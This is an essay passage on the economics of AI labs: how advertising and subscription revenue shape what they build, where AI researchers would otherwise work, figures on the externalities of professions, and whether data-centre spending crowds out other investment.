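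Subscriptions can reward emotional attachment as well. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults, though the company then postponed it. Mustafa Suleyman said Microsoft would not offer such a service. An extra hour with an AI companion earns a subscription company nothing directly, but a user attached to the companion is less likely to cancel. The earlier contrast between advertisers' money and a monthly fee is therefore too simple for this kind of product.

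All five build coding agents, as one would expect if employers will pay to save programmers' time. These agents also speed up the labs' own research, so a firm might build one even if it had no customers for it.

All five firms do some scientific work, though this is harder to explain by revenue. It can attract staff and improve a company's reputation, and pharmaceutical companies will pay for part of it. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to turn DeepMind's methods into medicines, has 18 or 19 drug programmes, according to Dubach. Anthropic has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science.

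The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Meta had disbanded the team behind ESMFold, a model that had predicted more than 600 million protein structures. Some of the researchers founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, which Biohub took over in November 2025. Biohub is a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Meta probably disbanded the team because protein research did little for an advertising business, though it suited a charity well. Zuckerberg funds Biohub, so a dislike of biology is unlikely to be the reason. This is only one case, but it is more revealing than the table because it holds the owner constant, which a comparison between firms can't do.

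### Advertising in chatbots

Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, and Google has shown them in AI Mode since 2025. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements they see on its other services. But the dispute is mostly about OpenAI, whose chatbot became well known without showing advertisements.

On 2 December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026), Altman postponed advertising along with AI agents for health and shopping. Competition for users thus delayed both a source of revenue and possibly useful applications.

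Six weeks later the company announced a test in the United States. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that advertisements let more people use good AI for free or with fewer limits. The advertisements would appear below answers for adults on the free and $8 plans, but not near topics such as health and politics. More expensive plans would have none. Free users can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

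OpenAI promised that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

Anthropic decided not to put advertisements in Claude. Its first reason, given in *Claude is a space to think*, is that people often tell a chatbot more personal things than they would type into a search engine. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant should look for the cause, but one that earns money from advertising also has a reason to try to sell something. Even advertisements outside the answer would give the company a reason to want longer and more frequent conversations. Anthropic also argues that such incentives tend to grow once a company has revenue targets.

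Refusing advertisements costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and it concedes that other companies might reasonably decide differently. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Without advertisements, it would have to raise the money to serve them from another source or offer them less. Hobart's argument about advertising as a way of paying applies well here.

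Anthropic's prediction that advertising will spread has some early support. In January, OpenAI planned to place ads at the bottom of answers, chosen by the topic of the conversation. By August, it could also use a user's wider ChatGPT history to choose them, depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says the company will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or set their bids to produce results such as sales. This gives OpenAI good reason to want conversations to end in a purchase and little reason to prolong them for their own sake.

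Google has moved in the same direction. In January 2026, Hassabis said Google had no plans to put advertisements in the Gemini app, its main chatbot. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app has since passed a billion monthly users. In December, Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* that Google planned to use conversations to identify when someone might want to buy something.

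None of this shows that advertisers have influenced an answer. OpenAI said after the first weeks that it had seen no effect on its measures of users' trust. But users can trust a skewed answer, particularly if the skew is slight. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that people cannot check for skew without access to the company's training data and methods.

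Outsiders could run a partial test by asking for product advice through many free and paid accounts and comparing the answers. If sponsored products came up more often in the free accounts, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI. If they didn't, that would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the same model may serve both groups, and any bias from training would then appear in both sets of answers.

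### What the advertisements earn

OpenAI usually reports advertising revenue as a run rate, which extends recent revenue over a year. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach* (2026), the company claimed a run rate of $100 million in March and $1 billion at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the chief financial officer, put it at $2 billion before the Christmas shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so the $3 billion rate may not last.

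OpenAI's actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be far lower, at about $0.9 billion if the rate climbed steadily between those dates and stays at $3 billion through December. The company had expected $2.5 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches 1 billion ad milestone*.

Even $3 billion from advertising is only about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate, which Forlini (2026) reports as roughly $50 billion in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Advertising can't yet explain much of what OpenAI builds, but it might come to earn far more. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, so $3 billion is $3 a year from each, whereas Facebook earned about $38 from each user worldwide in 2022. If ChatGPT earned as much per user, advertising would bring in $38 billion a year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's current run rate.

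OpenAI has reason to try. Its total run rate had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below its expectations, according to Forlini. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company also lost $13.5 billion from operations in the last quarter.

### Who has the right to refuse revenue

An owner can in principle turn money down, so it matters who has the right to decide. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, has separated that right from share ownership about as thoroughly as a listed company can. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement set out in Anthropic's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On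 almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

The founders can give away most of their wealth without losing this vote, though their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders who wanted advertisements in Claude would therefore have almost no way to get them.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation has appointed the board of the company that runs ChatGPT since a reorganisation in October 2025. At the time, the foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation could appoint directors who opposed advertising, but the company would still have to pay for free users' computing.

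Founders with a majority of the votes also control Meta and Alphabet, two of the largest advertising businesses in the world. The one lab in the table that refuses advertisements is founder-controlled too, while a non-profit controls a lab that has just started selling them. Revenue predicts these firms' choices better than the form of control does. Control rights matter most when the controllers want something that conflicts with revenue, and Anthropic has not yet had to choose between advertising and serious financial trouble. It promises only to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its decision to refuse advertisements.

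### Hassabis on chatbots and science

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the race to build chatbots took effort away from science. He told the video journalist Cleo Abram that if he'd had his way, the company would have left the technology "in the lab for longer", done more work like AlphaFold and "maybe cured cancer or something like that" (quoted in Dubach).

Hassabis wanted to approach the last stages of general AI in the manner of CERN, the European physics laboratory, with scientists working carefully and understanding each step. He thought this might take a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, specialised programs like AlphaFold would have brought practical benefits. He says DeepMind had systems "fairly equivalent" to ChatGPT but chose not to release them. Then ChatGPT came out and proved good enough for consumers, and Hassabis became responsible for Google's consumer AI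 as well as its science.

In this account, the push came from competition, not from a change of owner or revenue, since Alphabet had owned DeepMind since 2014 and relied on advertising throughout. Advertising funded years of freedom for Hassabis while Search was safe, but protecting that business gave Alphabet a strong reason to end his freedom once a rival threatened it. Hassabis also sees benefits in the race, including very fast progress and public access to models perhaps three to six months behind the labs' own.

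Dubach tries to put a size on the loss by comparing what companies spend on chatbots and on science. The comparisons are uneven. AlphaFold's training used 128 chips for about 11 days, which he prices at $32 an hour each and puts at under $1 million. The sum is

128 chips × 264 hours × $32 = $1.08 million

This is slightly over, but it hardly affects Dubach's point. He says OpenAI spent $2.3 billion on running its models in 2024, or about $6.3 million a day, so AlphaFold's training did cost less than a day of that spending. Meta's capital spending is now about $380 million a day. The first $320 million of the Genesis Mission is less than one day of Meta's spending, although Dubach claims only that it is less than a week's.

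Other figures are wrong. Dubach says GPT-4.5 cost more than $500 million to train, but later says $2.3 billion was 15 times its training cost, which implies a cost of about $150 million. He also puts the entire federal science budget at $3.3 billion, though the National Institutes of Health alone spends more than ten times that.

Even the sound comparisons measure the wrong thing, the price of one training run, which leaves out the salaries of the people who spent years designing AlphaFold. Dubach's better argument is that money for computers was never the bottleneck, and that the researchers' choice of problems mattered instead. If so, we should measure the loss in researchers' time, but nobody outside Google knows how many of them moved from science to Gemini.

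Dubach also argues that the chatbot industry trains people in the wrong skills for science. This looked more plausible before 2026. The industry's general language models have since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These proofs don't make up for drugs that nobody developed, but any estimate of the science lost to chatbots now has to subtract the science that chatbots have made possible.

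### A harmful industry that adds to GDP

Daron Acemoglu argues that the AI industry as a whole favours automation and making money from people online over tools that would let workers do new and more valuable things. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he asks which apps are "really going to change how we do things".

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first estimates the gain from automating existing work over ten years. He takes about 20% of tasks to be within AI's reach and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those. Costs in the affected tasks fall by a little over 14%. Multiplying the three gives

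0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a total productivity gain of 0.66% for the decade, a very small one. He then considers new tasks that harm people, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. GDP counts the revenue from these tasks as output whether or not anyone is better off. In his illustration, they add about 2% to GDP and lower welfare by about 0.72%:

2% × (−0.36) = −0.72%

So each dollar of added GDP comes with 36 cents of harm. If that were right, harmful uses would more than cancel the benefits of automation.

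The 36 cents is based on an early version of Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with students. The natural way to get such a ratio is to divide what students would pay for everyone to quit an app by what they would need to be paid to quit alone. In the published results, this gives 24 ÷ 55, or 0.44, for TikTok and 6 ÷ 47, or 0.13, for Instagram. Weighting the apps by their number of users gives 0.33, close to Acemoglu's figure. But the welfare loss varies widely with the choice of app, from 0.26% using Instagram's ratio to 0.87% using TikTok's.

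If Acemoglu got the ratio this way, it also doesn't match the GDP figure he applies it to. The $55 is what TikTok is worth to a student whose friends all use it, but GDP includes the platform's revenue, not that value. Across both apps, the average student would pay about $17 for everyone to quit. If the apps earned $16 a month from each student, as Facebook did from its North American users, each dollar of revenue would come with about a dollar of harm. Acemoglu's 2% of GDP would then lower welfare by about 2%, nearly three times his figure.

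Maxwell Tabarrok raises a more basic objection, that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI will resemble social media or that harmful new tasks will outweigh useful ones. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity by more than cost savings do, but he leaves out the useful ones and illustrates only the harmful ones. His 0.66% figure includes neither kind. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) makes a similar complaint, doubting that people wish the image generator Midjourney didn't exist and use it only because their friends do.

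Tabarrok is right that the 2% is an assumption about how much of the economy harmful AI will occupy. The ratio may be a fair guess for a feed of generated videos, where people want to see what their friends are watching. It has no obvious bearing on a coding agent or a program that reads mammograms, and the five firms build all of these.

Acemoglu's small estimate of the benefits has held up less well. He left out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, he considered new discoveries one of the few things that could change his estimate much. Within two years AI was making such discoveries, at least in mathematics, although it is too early to see their effects in productivity statistics.

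### Do companies narrow research?

Revenue may affect which research topics get attention, as well as which products get built. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI papers and found that it had recently stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, AI's effects on society, and applications in areas such as health.

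This matches the more recent finding by Miserocchi and colleagues that researchers who join top firms produce more highly cited work in AI and less in the rest of computer science. We would also see this pattern if deep learning were the best idea available and companies recognised it first. That explanation has become more plausible with the success of language models since 2020, but it doesn't explain why health gets less attention, since deep learning works well on medical images.

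None of these studies separates companies that depend on advertising from companies that don't. Among the five firms in the table, Alphabet and Meta depend on advertising, but they are also older and much more profitable than OpenAI and Anthropic, and they already have billions of users. Any of these differences could explain what they build. With only five firms and at least as many differences between them, no statistical method can isolate the one responsible.

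The applications a company chooses to build may also shape its revenue. Anthropic might build coding agents because businesses pay for them, or that revenue might result from its founders' choice to build them, and it would look the same in both cases.

Watching one firm change its source of revenue, as OpenAI began to do in 2026, would be more informative. OpenAI introduced advertisements first in the United States, then in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and later in more than 40 countries. A researcher with access to its data could check whether conversations in each country grew longer, or turned to shopping more often, after the advertisements began. But OpenAI builds much the same ChatGPT for every country, so this comparison would miss any effect on what its engineers choose to build.

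## Where the same people and money would otherwise have gone

Whether ChatGPT's engineers are wasting their talent depends on what they would have done instead, so even a complete record of what they build would not settle the question. People who can do AI research might otherwise work at a university, start-up, bank or rival lab, or in another industry, and the answer differs for each.

### What each profession adds per dollar of pay

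In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) compare many of these alternatives by the externality each profession creates per dollar its members earn. They needed this measure to study whether taxes could steer able people into more useful work.

They did not measure the externalities themselves. They took estimates from earlier research, expressed each as a share of all American income, and divided by the profession's own share of income in 2005:

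externality per dollar = externality as a share of all income ÷ profession's share of all income

For finance this is −1.4% ÷ 4.3%, or −0.33, so each dollar a financier earns costs other people 33 cents.

| Profession | Externality (share of all income) | Share of income | Externality per dollar | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | +16.7% | 1.8% | +9.28 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research brings |
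| Teaching | +7.3% | 3.2% | +2.28 | Effect of schooling on earnings |
| Engineering and programming | +0.6% | 3.9% | +0.15 | Growth in countries with more engineering students |
| Sales, including advertising | 0 | 3.3% | 0 | No usable estimate |
| Law | −0.2% | 2.1% | −0.10 | Growth in countries with more law students |
| Finance | −1.4% | 4.3% | −0.33 | Extra fees of funds that try to beat the market |

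The finance figure treats those extra fees as pure waste. Lockwood and colleagues justify this with evidence that share and bond prices predict companies' earnings no better than in 1960, although finance has grown enormously since. The engineering and law figures come from a comparison of countries by Murphy and colleagues, who found that the benefit of engineers faded once they held other differences between countries constant.

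The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives a slightly different figure for research, 8.8, in *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* (2017). The similarity is a coincidence. 80,000 Hours averaged three estimates of the research externality from a later draft to get 9.7% of all income, then apparently divided by research's share of workers (1.1%) instead of its share of income (1.8%), which would have given 5.4. Its figures for engineering (0.1) and finance (−0.3) agree with the table.

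### Leaving a university and leaving a bank

Suppose an academic earns $100,000 a year and a financial analyst earns $300,000, and a platform offers each of them $300,000 to work as an engineer. Lockwood and colleagues assume that pay equals private return, so

social return = pay × (1 + externality per dollar)

The academic's work is worth $100,000 × 10.28, or $1,028,000 a year, to society. The analyst's is worth $300,000 × 0.67, or $201,000, and the platform engineer's is worth $300,000 × 1.15, or $345,000. Society therefore loses $683,000 a year when the academic moves to the platform and gains $144,000 when the analyst does. Hammerbacher came to Facebook from an investment bank, so by these figures his move did some good.

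Finance was a likely alternative for people like him. Lockwood and colleagues cite a study by Claudia Goldin and others of male Harvard alumni. In the cohorts of 1969 to 1972, more than twice as many went into academia as into finance. In the cohorts twenty years later, finance was 50% more common than academia. If the technology industry has since hired people who would otherwise have gone into banking, some of that hiring has been a gain even on a harsh view of advertising.

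### How easily the answer changes

The loss from the academic's move depends almost entirely on the research figure, which measures the value of medical research, not computer science. Lockwood and colleagues also report two much lower estimates. One uses Jones and Williams' work on how much research the whole economy should do. The other counts only the extra profits that universities bring to nearby firms.

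| Basis of the research estimate | Externality per dollar | Value of the academic's work | Effect of moving to the platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research | 9.28 | $1,028,000 | −$683,000 |
| Research across the economy | 3.0 | $400,000 | −$55,000 |
| Profits of firms near universities | 1.5 | $250,000 | +$95,000 |

The lowest estimate leaves out most of the purposes of research, so it is better treated as a lower bound. But this move does harm only if the figure is above 2.45, and nobody has estimated such a figure for AI research.

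AI staff also fit badly into the categories. Professors and scientists count as research, programmers count as engineering, IT professionals fall into a group with an externality of zero, and advertising agents count as sales. The high-income data use the occupations people write on their tax returns, so if the academic called herself a scientist at the platform instead of an engineer, her work there would be worth about $3.1 million a year by this method, and the move would become a gain of $2 million. Lockwood and colleagues assumed an externality of zero for advertising because theory allows it to do good or harm and they knew of no comprehensive estimate.

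Every figure is also an average over a whole profession. 80,000 Hours points out that an extra worker usually adds less than the average, because others in the profession have already taken the best opportunities. Someone who takes a job may displace another person who would have done it.

When an academic leaves for the platform, the harm depends on which job ends up empty. Suppose the university replaces the academic with someone equally good who would otherwise have gone into finance. The university loses nothing, the platform gains an engineer, and only the job at the bank stays empty. The total effect is a gain of $144,000, the same as if the platform had hired the analyst directly. American universities did keep adding AI researchers while firms were hiring so many of them, but there may be no equally good replacement for a leading professor, the kind of researcher firms want most.

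### Taxing professions

If these figures are right, an income tax would do little to move skilled workers into research. In Lockwood and colleagues' model, the best possible income tax makes people only 1.2% better off than no income tax, and it raises research's share of skilled workers only from 5.9% to 6.2%. The effect is small because a high rate falls on well-paid scientists as well as financiers, and people who leave finance can go into many jobs besides research.

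Subsidising researchers works far better in the model than an income tax. If extra researchers somewhat get in one another's way, the best subsidy is about $3.92 for each dollar they earn, and people end up 37.3% better off than with no income tax. Almost 45% of skilled workers then do research, about seven times the actual share. Another version of the model, in which externalities shrink as professions grow, has a smaller best subsidy and a gain of 99.5%. In the published paper, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) keep the general conclusion that the gains from taxing and subsidising particular professions are much larger than those from an income tax.

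Targeting seems to work better than a general tax, but the estimated size of the gain deserves little trust because it applies a figure for past medical research to a world in which nearly half of all skilled workers are researchers. Lockwood and colleagues urge much more caution about these results than about those on the income tax.

Lockwood also doubts that such taxes would work in practice. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he predicted that financial consultants would start to describe themselves as educating their clients, and that industries would lobby over the rates. An AI company could change its engineers' job titles even more easily. Lockwood prefers larger research grants and higher pay for good teachers, which reward the work instead of the job title.

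### Other companies and start-ups

Categories this broad can't show whether a researcher would do more good at one company than at another. *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?* (Lehr, 2026) studies this question for companies listed on American stock exchanges. If nothing stood in the way, a firm with an unusually high return on research would hire more researchers until its return fell to the level of other firms'. Large, lasting differences in return are therefore a sign that research staff and money are in the wrong places.

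Lehr measures the return by dividing the value of a firm's new patents by its research spending over five years. He values each patent by the movement in the firm's share price when the patent office grants it. A firm at the 75th percentile earns nearly twice the return of the median firm, and firms with high returns tend to keep them for years.

Suppose two equally good labs share 100 researchers, and each lab's output rises with the square root of its staff, as Lehr assumes. With 50 researchers each, they produce 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14 units. With 90 in one and 10 in the other, they produce 9.49 + 3.16 = 12.65 units, or 11% less. With that uneven split, one more researcher would add about three times as much output at the small lab as at the large one.

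Lehr estimates that misallocated research reduced American productivity growth by 11% between 1975 and 2014. He attributes 32% of the later slowdown in growth to misallocation getting worse. These figures come from his May 2026 draft and are still changing. The previous September, Lehr (2025) put them at 18% and 25%. His standard for comparison is the life sciences, where the allocation stayed about equally good throughout. This is more realistic than comparing with a perfect allocation, which would give a loss of 21%. In his most cautious checks, misallocation still accounts for about 20% of the slowdown.

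On Lehr's figures, productivity growth fell from 0.5% a year to 0.3%, and worsening misallocation accounts for a third of that slowdown, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. That is a small change, but over a decade it adds up to roughly 0.6% of output, a large sum in an economy the size of America's.

Lehr finds that returns are higher at firms that employ more inventors, which suggests that these firms should hire more of them, not fewer. His explanation is that a dominant employer hires too few people because each extra hire would push up everyone's pay. An article published by the IMF (2024) argues almost the opposite, that giant firms have crowded out more innovative small ones. *Innovative Resources Moving to Large Firms Likely Isn't the Reason* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, disputes the evidence for that.

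The disagreement is partly about what counts as a return. A patent can be worth a lot to its owner because it keeps competitors away, and Lehr tried to separate this private value from the contribution to growth, with mixed results. *Good Rents versus Bad Rents*, a study of French manufacturers, concludes that a planner would move research towards firms with large innovations that other firms can learn from, and not towards firms that are profitable only because they produce cheaply. An AI lab's size alone doesn't show which kind of firm it is.

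Lehr's data also stop in 2014 and cover only listed firms that patent regularly, so they include no universities, few young companies and none of the current boom. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s is one suggestive precedent, because the allocation among information technology firms became much worse during it and then recovered strongly.

There is even less evidence about start-ups. Lockwood suspects that founding a company benefits other people, but he and his colleagues left this out because they couldn't find a good estimate. Someone who leaves a start-up for Google may have been working on a product as useful as Transpara, or on a photo-sharing app that would have closed within a year.

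### When high pay moves people

Many of the largest pay offers go to people who already work at another AI lab. Suppose five labs employ a total of 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each, and nobody outside the labs can do the work. Each lab then offers $2 million to attract the others' staff. If the offers cancel out and everyone stays where they are, the labs pay an extra $1 billion a year for the same research. The extra pay is a transfer from the labs to their researchers, so society loses nothing.

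Now suppose another 500 people at universities could do the same work, and the universities can't match the new offers. Some of those people will move, so the bidding war will change who does what. A rise in pay moves people only if some employers raise it more than others. If every possible employer raises it equally, the same fixed group of people earns more. The same is true in Lehr's model, where the total number of researchers is fixed, so an obstacle that affects all firms equally changes researchers' pay but not growth.

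Higher relative pay can draw many more workers into an industry that can recruit from outside, as it did in finance. Lockwood and colleagues report that pay in the part of finance that includes investment banks and fund managers rose from 1.09 times the average elsewhere in 1980 to 3.62 times in 2005. Its share of all workers rose from 0.35% to 0.87% over the same period. Banks could train almost any numerate graduate, but far fewer people have trained one of the most advanced AI models, so a lab that wants that experience has to hire from a rival.

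This makes the largest offers a poor measure of waste. A $250 million pay package may mean only that two labs wanted the same person. Whether her move helps society depends on what she does at each lab, and the difference could be close to zero if both are working on the same problems, as labs often are. She may also spend some months on garden leave, and her old project may stall without her. A modest pay rise that brings a hundred young academics into industry could matter much more.

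A cap on what AI labs can offer each other's researchers would mostly return money to the labs' owners. To keep researchers in academia, the cap would have to narrow the gap between academic and industry pay. A cap set well above academic pay would do little to keep most of them in universities.

### Training and recruiting more researchers

The supply of researchers can grow over time. *Defensive Hiring* found that it responds only weakly to pay, but that finding covers research in general. According to the Census study, the number of AI researchers in the United States grew almost fivefold between 2001 and 2019. Some of the additional researchers were new graduates, while others came from neighbouring fields such as statistics, so part of AI's growth was a loss to those fields. Training is also slow, so a student who chooses a doctorate because of this year's salaries won't be ready for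 work until about 2032.

Immigration can add experienced people much sooner, and the United States already depends on it. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who earned it in the United States.

An influx of researchers seems to help most where employers can create jobs for them, which AI companies can do easily at the moment, unlike universities. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany, and found that American patenting rose by 31% in their fields. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that after Soviet mathematicians began coming to America in the wake of 1991, American mathematicians working on the same topics published less and often moved to weaker universities, since the number of academic posts hardly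 grew.

Immigration rules can affect where researchers work as well as how many there are. In September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The fee is small for a lab that pays a researcher $1 million a year, but it is more than a university pays most postdoctoral researchers in a year. A researcher who moves from Beijing to California adds to the world's research only if she gets more done there.

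### What data centres displace

Money raises a separate question, because data centres mostly use up equipment, building work and electricity. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported in February that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $359 billion in 2025.

Paul Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), thinks AI spending is already squeezing out other investment. As a share of the economy, business investment in technology has risen sharply since the start of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. He argues that with unemployment fairly low, the labs and their suppliers compete with other borrowers for a limited pool of savings and so drive up interest rates. Higher rates reduce investment in homes and factories most, because the cost of borrowing matters more for assets that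 last for decades. It matters less to buyers of chips, which lose their value within a few years.

In the technology boom of the 1990s, by contrast, other investment rose too. Krugman thinks this was mainly because foreigners were investing heavily in the United States, which they aren't doing now.

Economists at Goldman Sachs reached a much milder conclusion two months earlier. As Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports, they put AI investment at about $600 billion for the year, or 2% of the economy. They estimated that the labs' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, or about $1 for every $60 of AI investment. They also found that companies may cut spending on other software to pay for AI, and that data centres take builders from other projects because contractors'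 margins on data centres are more than twice as high as on non-tech projects.

Krugman's charts show that other investment fell while AI investment rose, but not that one caused the other. In February a Pantheon analyst calculated that without AI, American companies' spending on equipment would have been falling, and called the decline "worryingly broad-based" (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). That decline is equally consistent with AI displacing other spending and with other businesses having their own reasons to hold back.

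For factory construction, the other reasons are clear. According to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. construction spending forecast to decline about 1% in 2026* (2026), forecasters expected spending on factories to fall this year by 17.4%, or about $37 billion, to $178 billion, because chip and battery plants begun in an earlier boom were past their most expensive stage. They expected spending on data centres to grow by about $11 billion. Even if all of that money had come from factories, it would explain less than a third of the drop.

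Builders' order books support the same conclusion. BL2020's *United States* reports that, in one contractors' association, members with data centre work had 11 months of orders waiting, while members without it had eight and a half. If data centres were leaving other customers short of builders, the firms without data centre work should have long backlogs. Their shorter backlogs suggest weak demand instead, although high interest rates could be one cause of that weakness, as Krugman would say.

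The evidence of displacement is much stronger for memory chips and electricity. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, that consumer memory prices recently rose by more than 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other buyers, and that Micron, a large manufacturer, is leaving the consumer market. Phones, cars and televisions need these chips. Data centres used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, before most of the present boom.

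Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a large part of the equipment is imported. A server built in Asia takes no workers away from an American factory, though somebody still has to finance it. Soto and colleagues also warn that the big firms' capital spending includes plenty that has nothing to do with AI, so the headline totals overstate AI spending. This is offset to some extent when the totals leave out leased data centres.

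The interest rate effect is still the largest uncertainty. Goldman's estimate dates from August, and Krugman wrote in October that AI was the main reason long-term rates had soared. If he is right, $10 billion is far too low.

### Chips can be replaced

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 that will last five years, and spends the first year using it to rank advertisements that benefit nobody. Society loses about $6,000, plus the electricity. The company can then use the same chip to study protein structures. If scientists need a second chip in the meantime, a factory can make one, and Soto and colleagues show that the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen steeply for years.

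A researcher who spends a year on advertisements can then change jobs and may take useful skills to the next one, as Hammerbacher did. But the scientists who needed her that year cannot quickly replace her, because educating another researcher takes more than twenty years. A dollar of wasted capital spending is therefore usually a smaller worry than a wasted dollar's worth of a rare researcher's time.

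The difference is smaller when factories can't keep up with demand. While memory is scarce, a chip in a data centre means one fewer for a carmaker, just as a researcher at one lab means one fewer for another. A chip that sits idle for three years also loses most of its value. Data centres can also indirectly draw researchers away from other work, because people who want to train large models go where the computers are.

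Some of what companies call investment is people's time. Krugman mentions the $80 billion that Meta spent on the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project, before largely abandoning it. Meta can reuse the buildings and perhaps some of the equipment. But a good part of the money presumably paid engineers, and the time they could have spent building something else can't be recovered.
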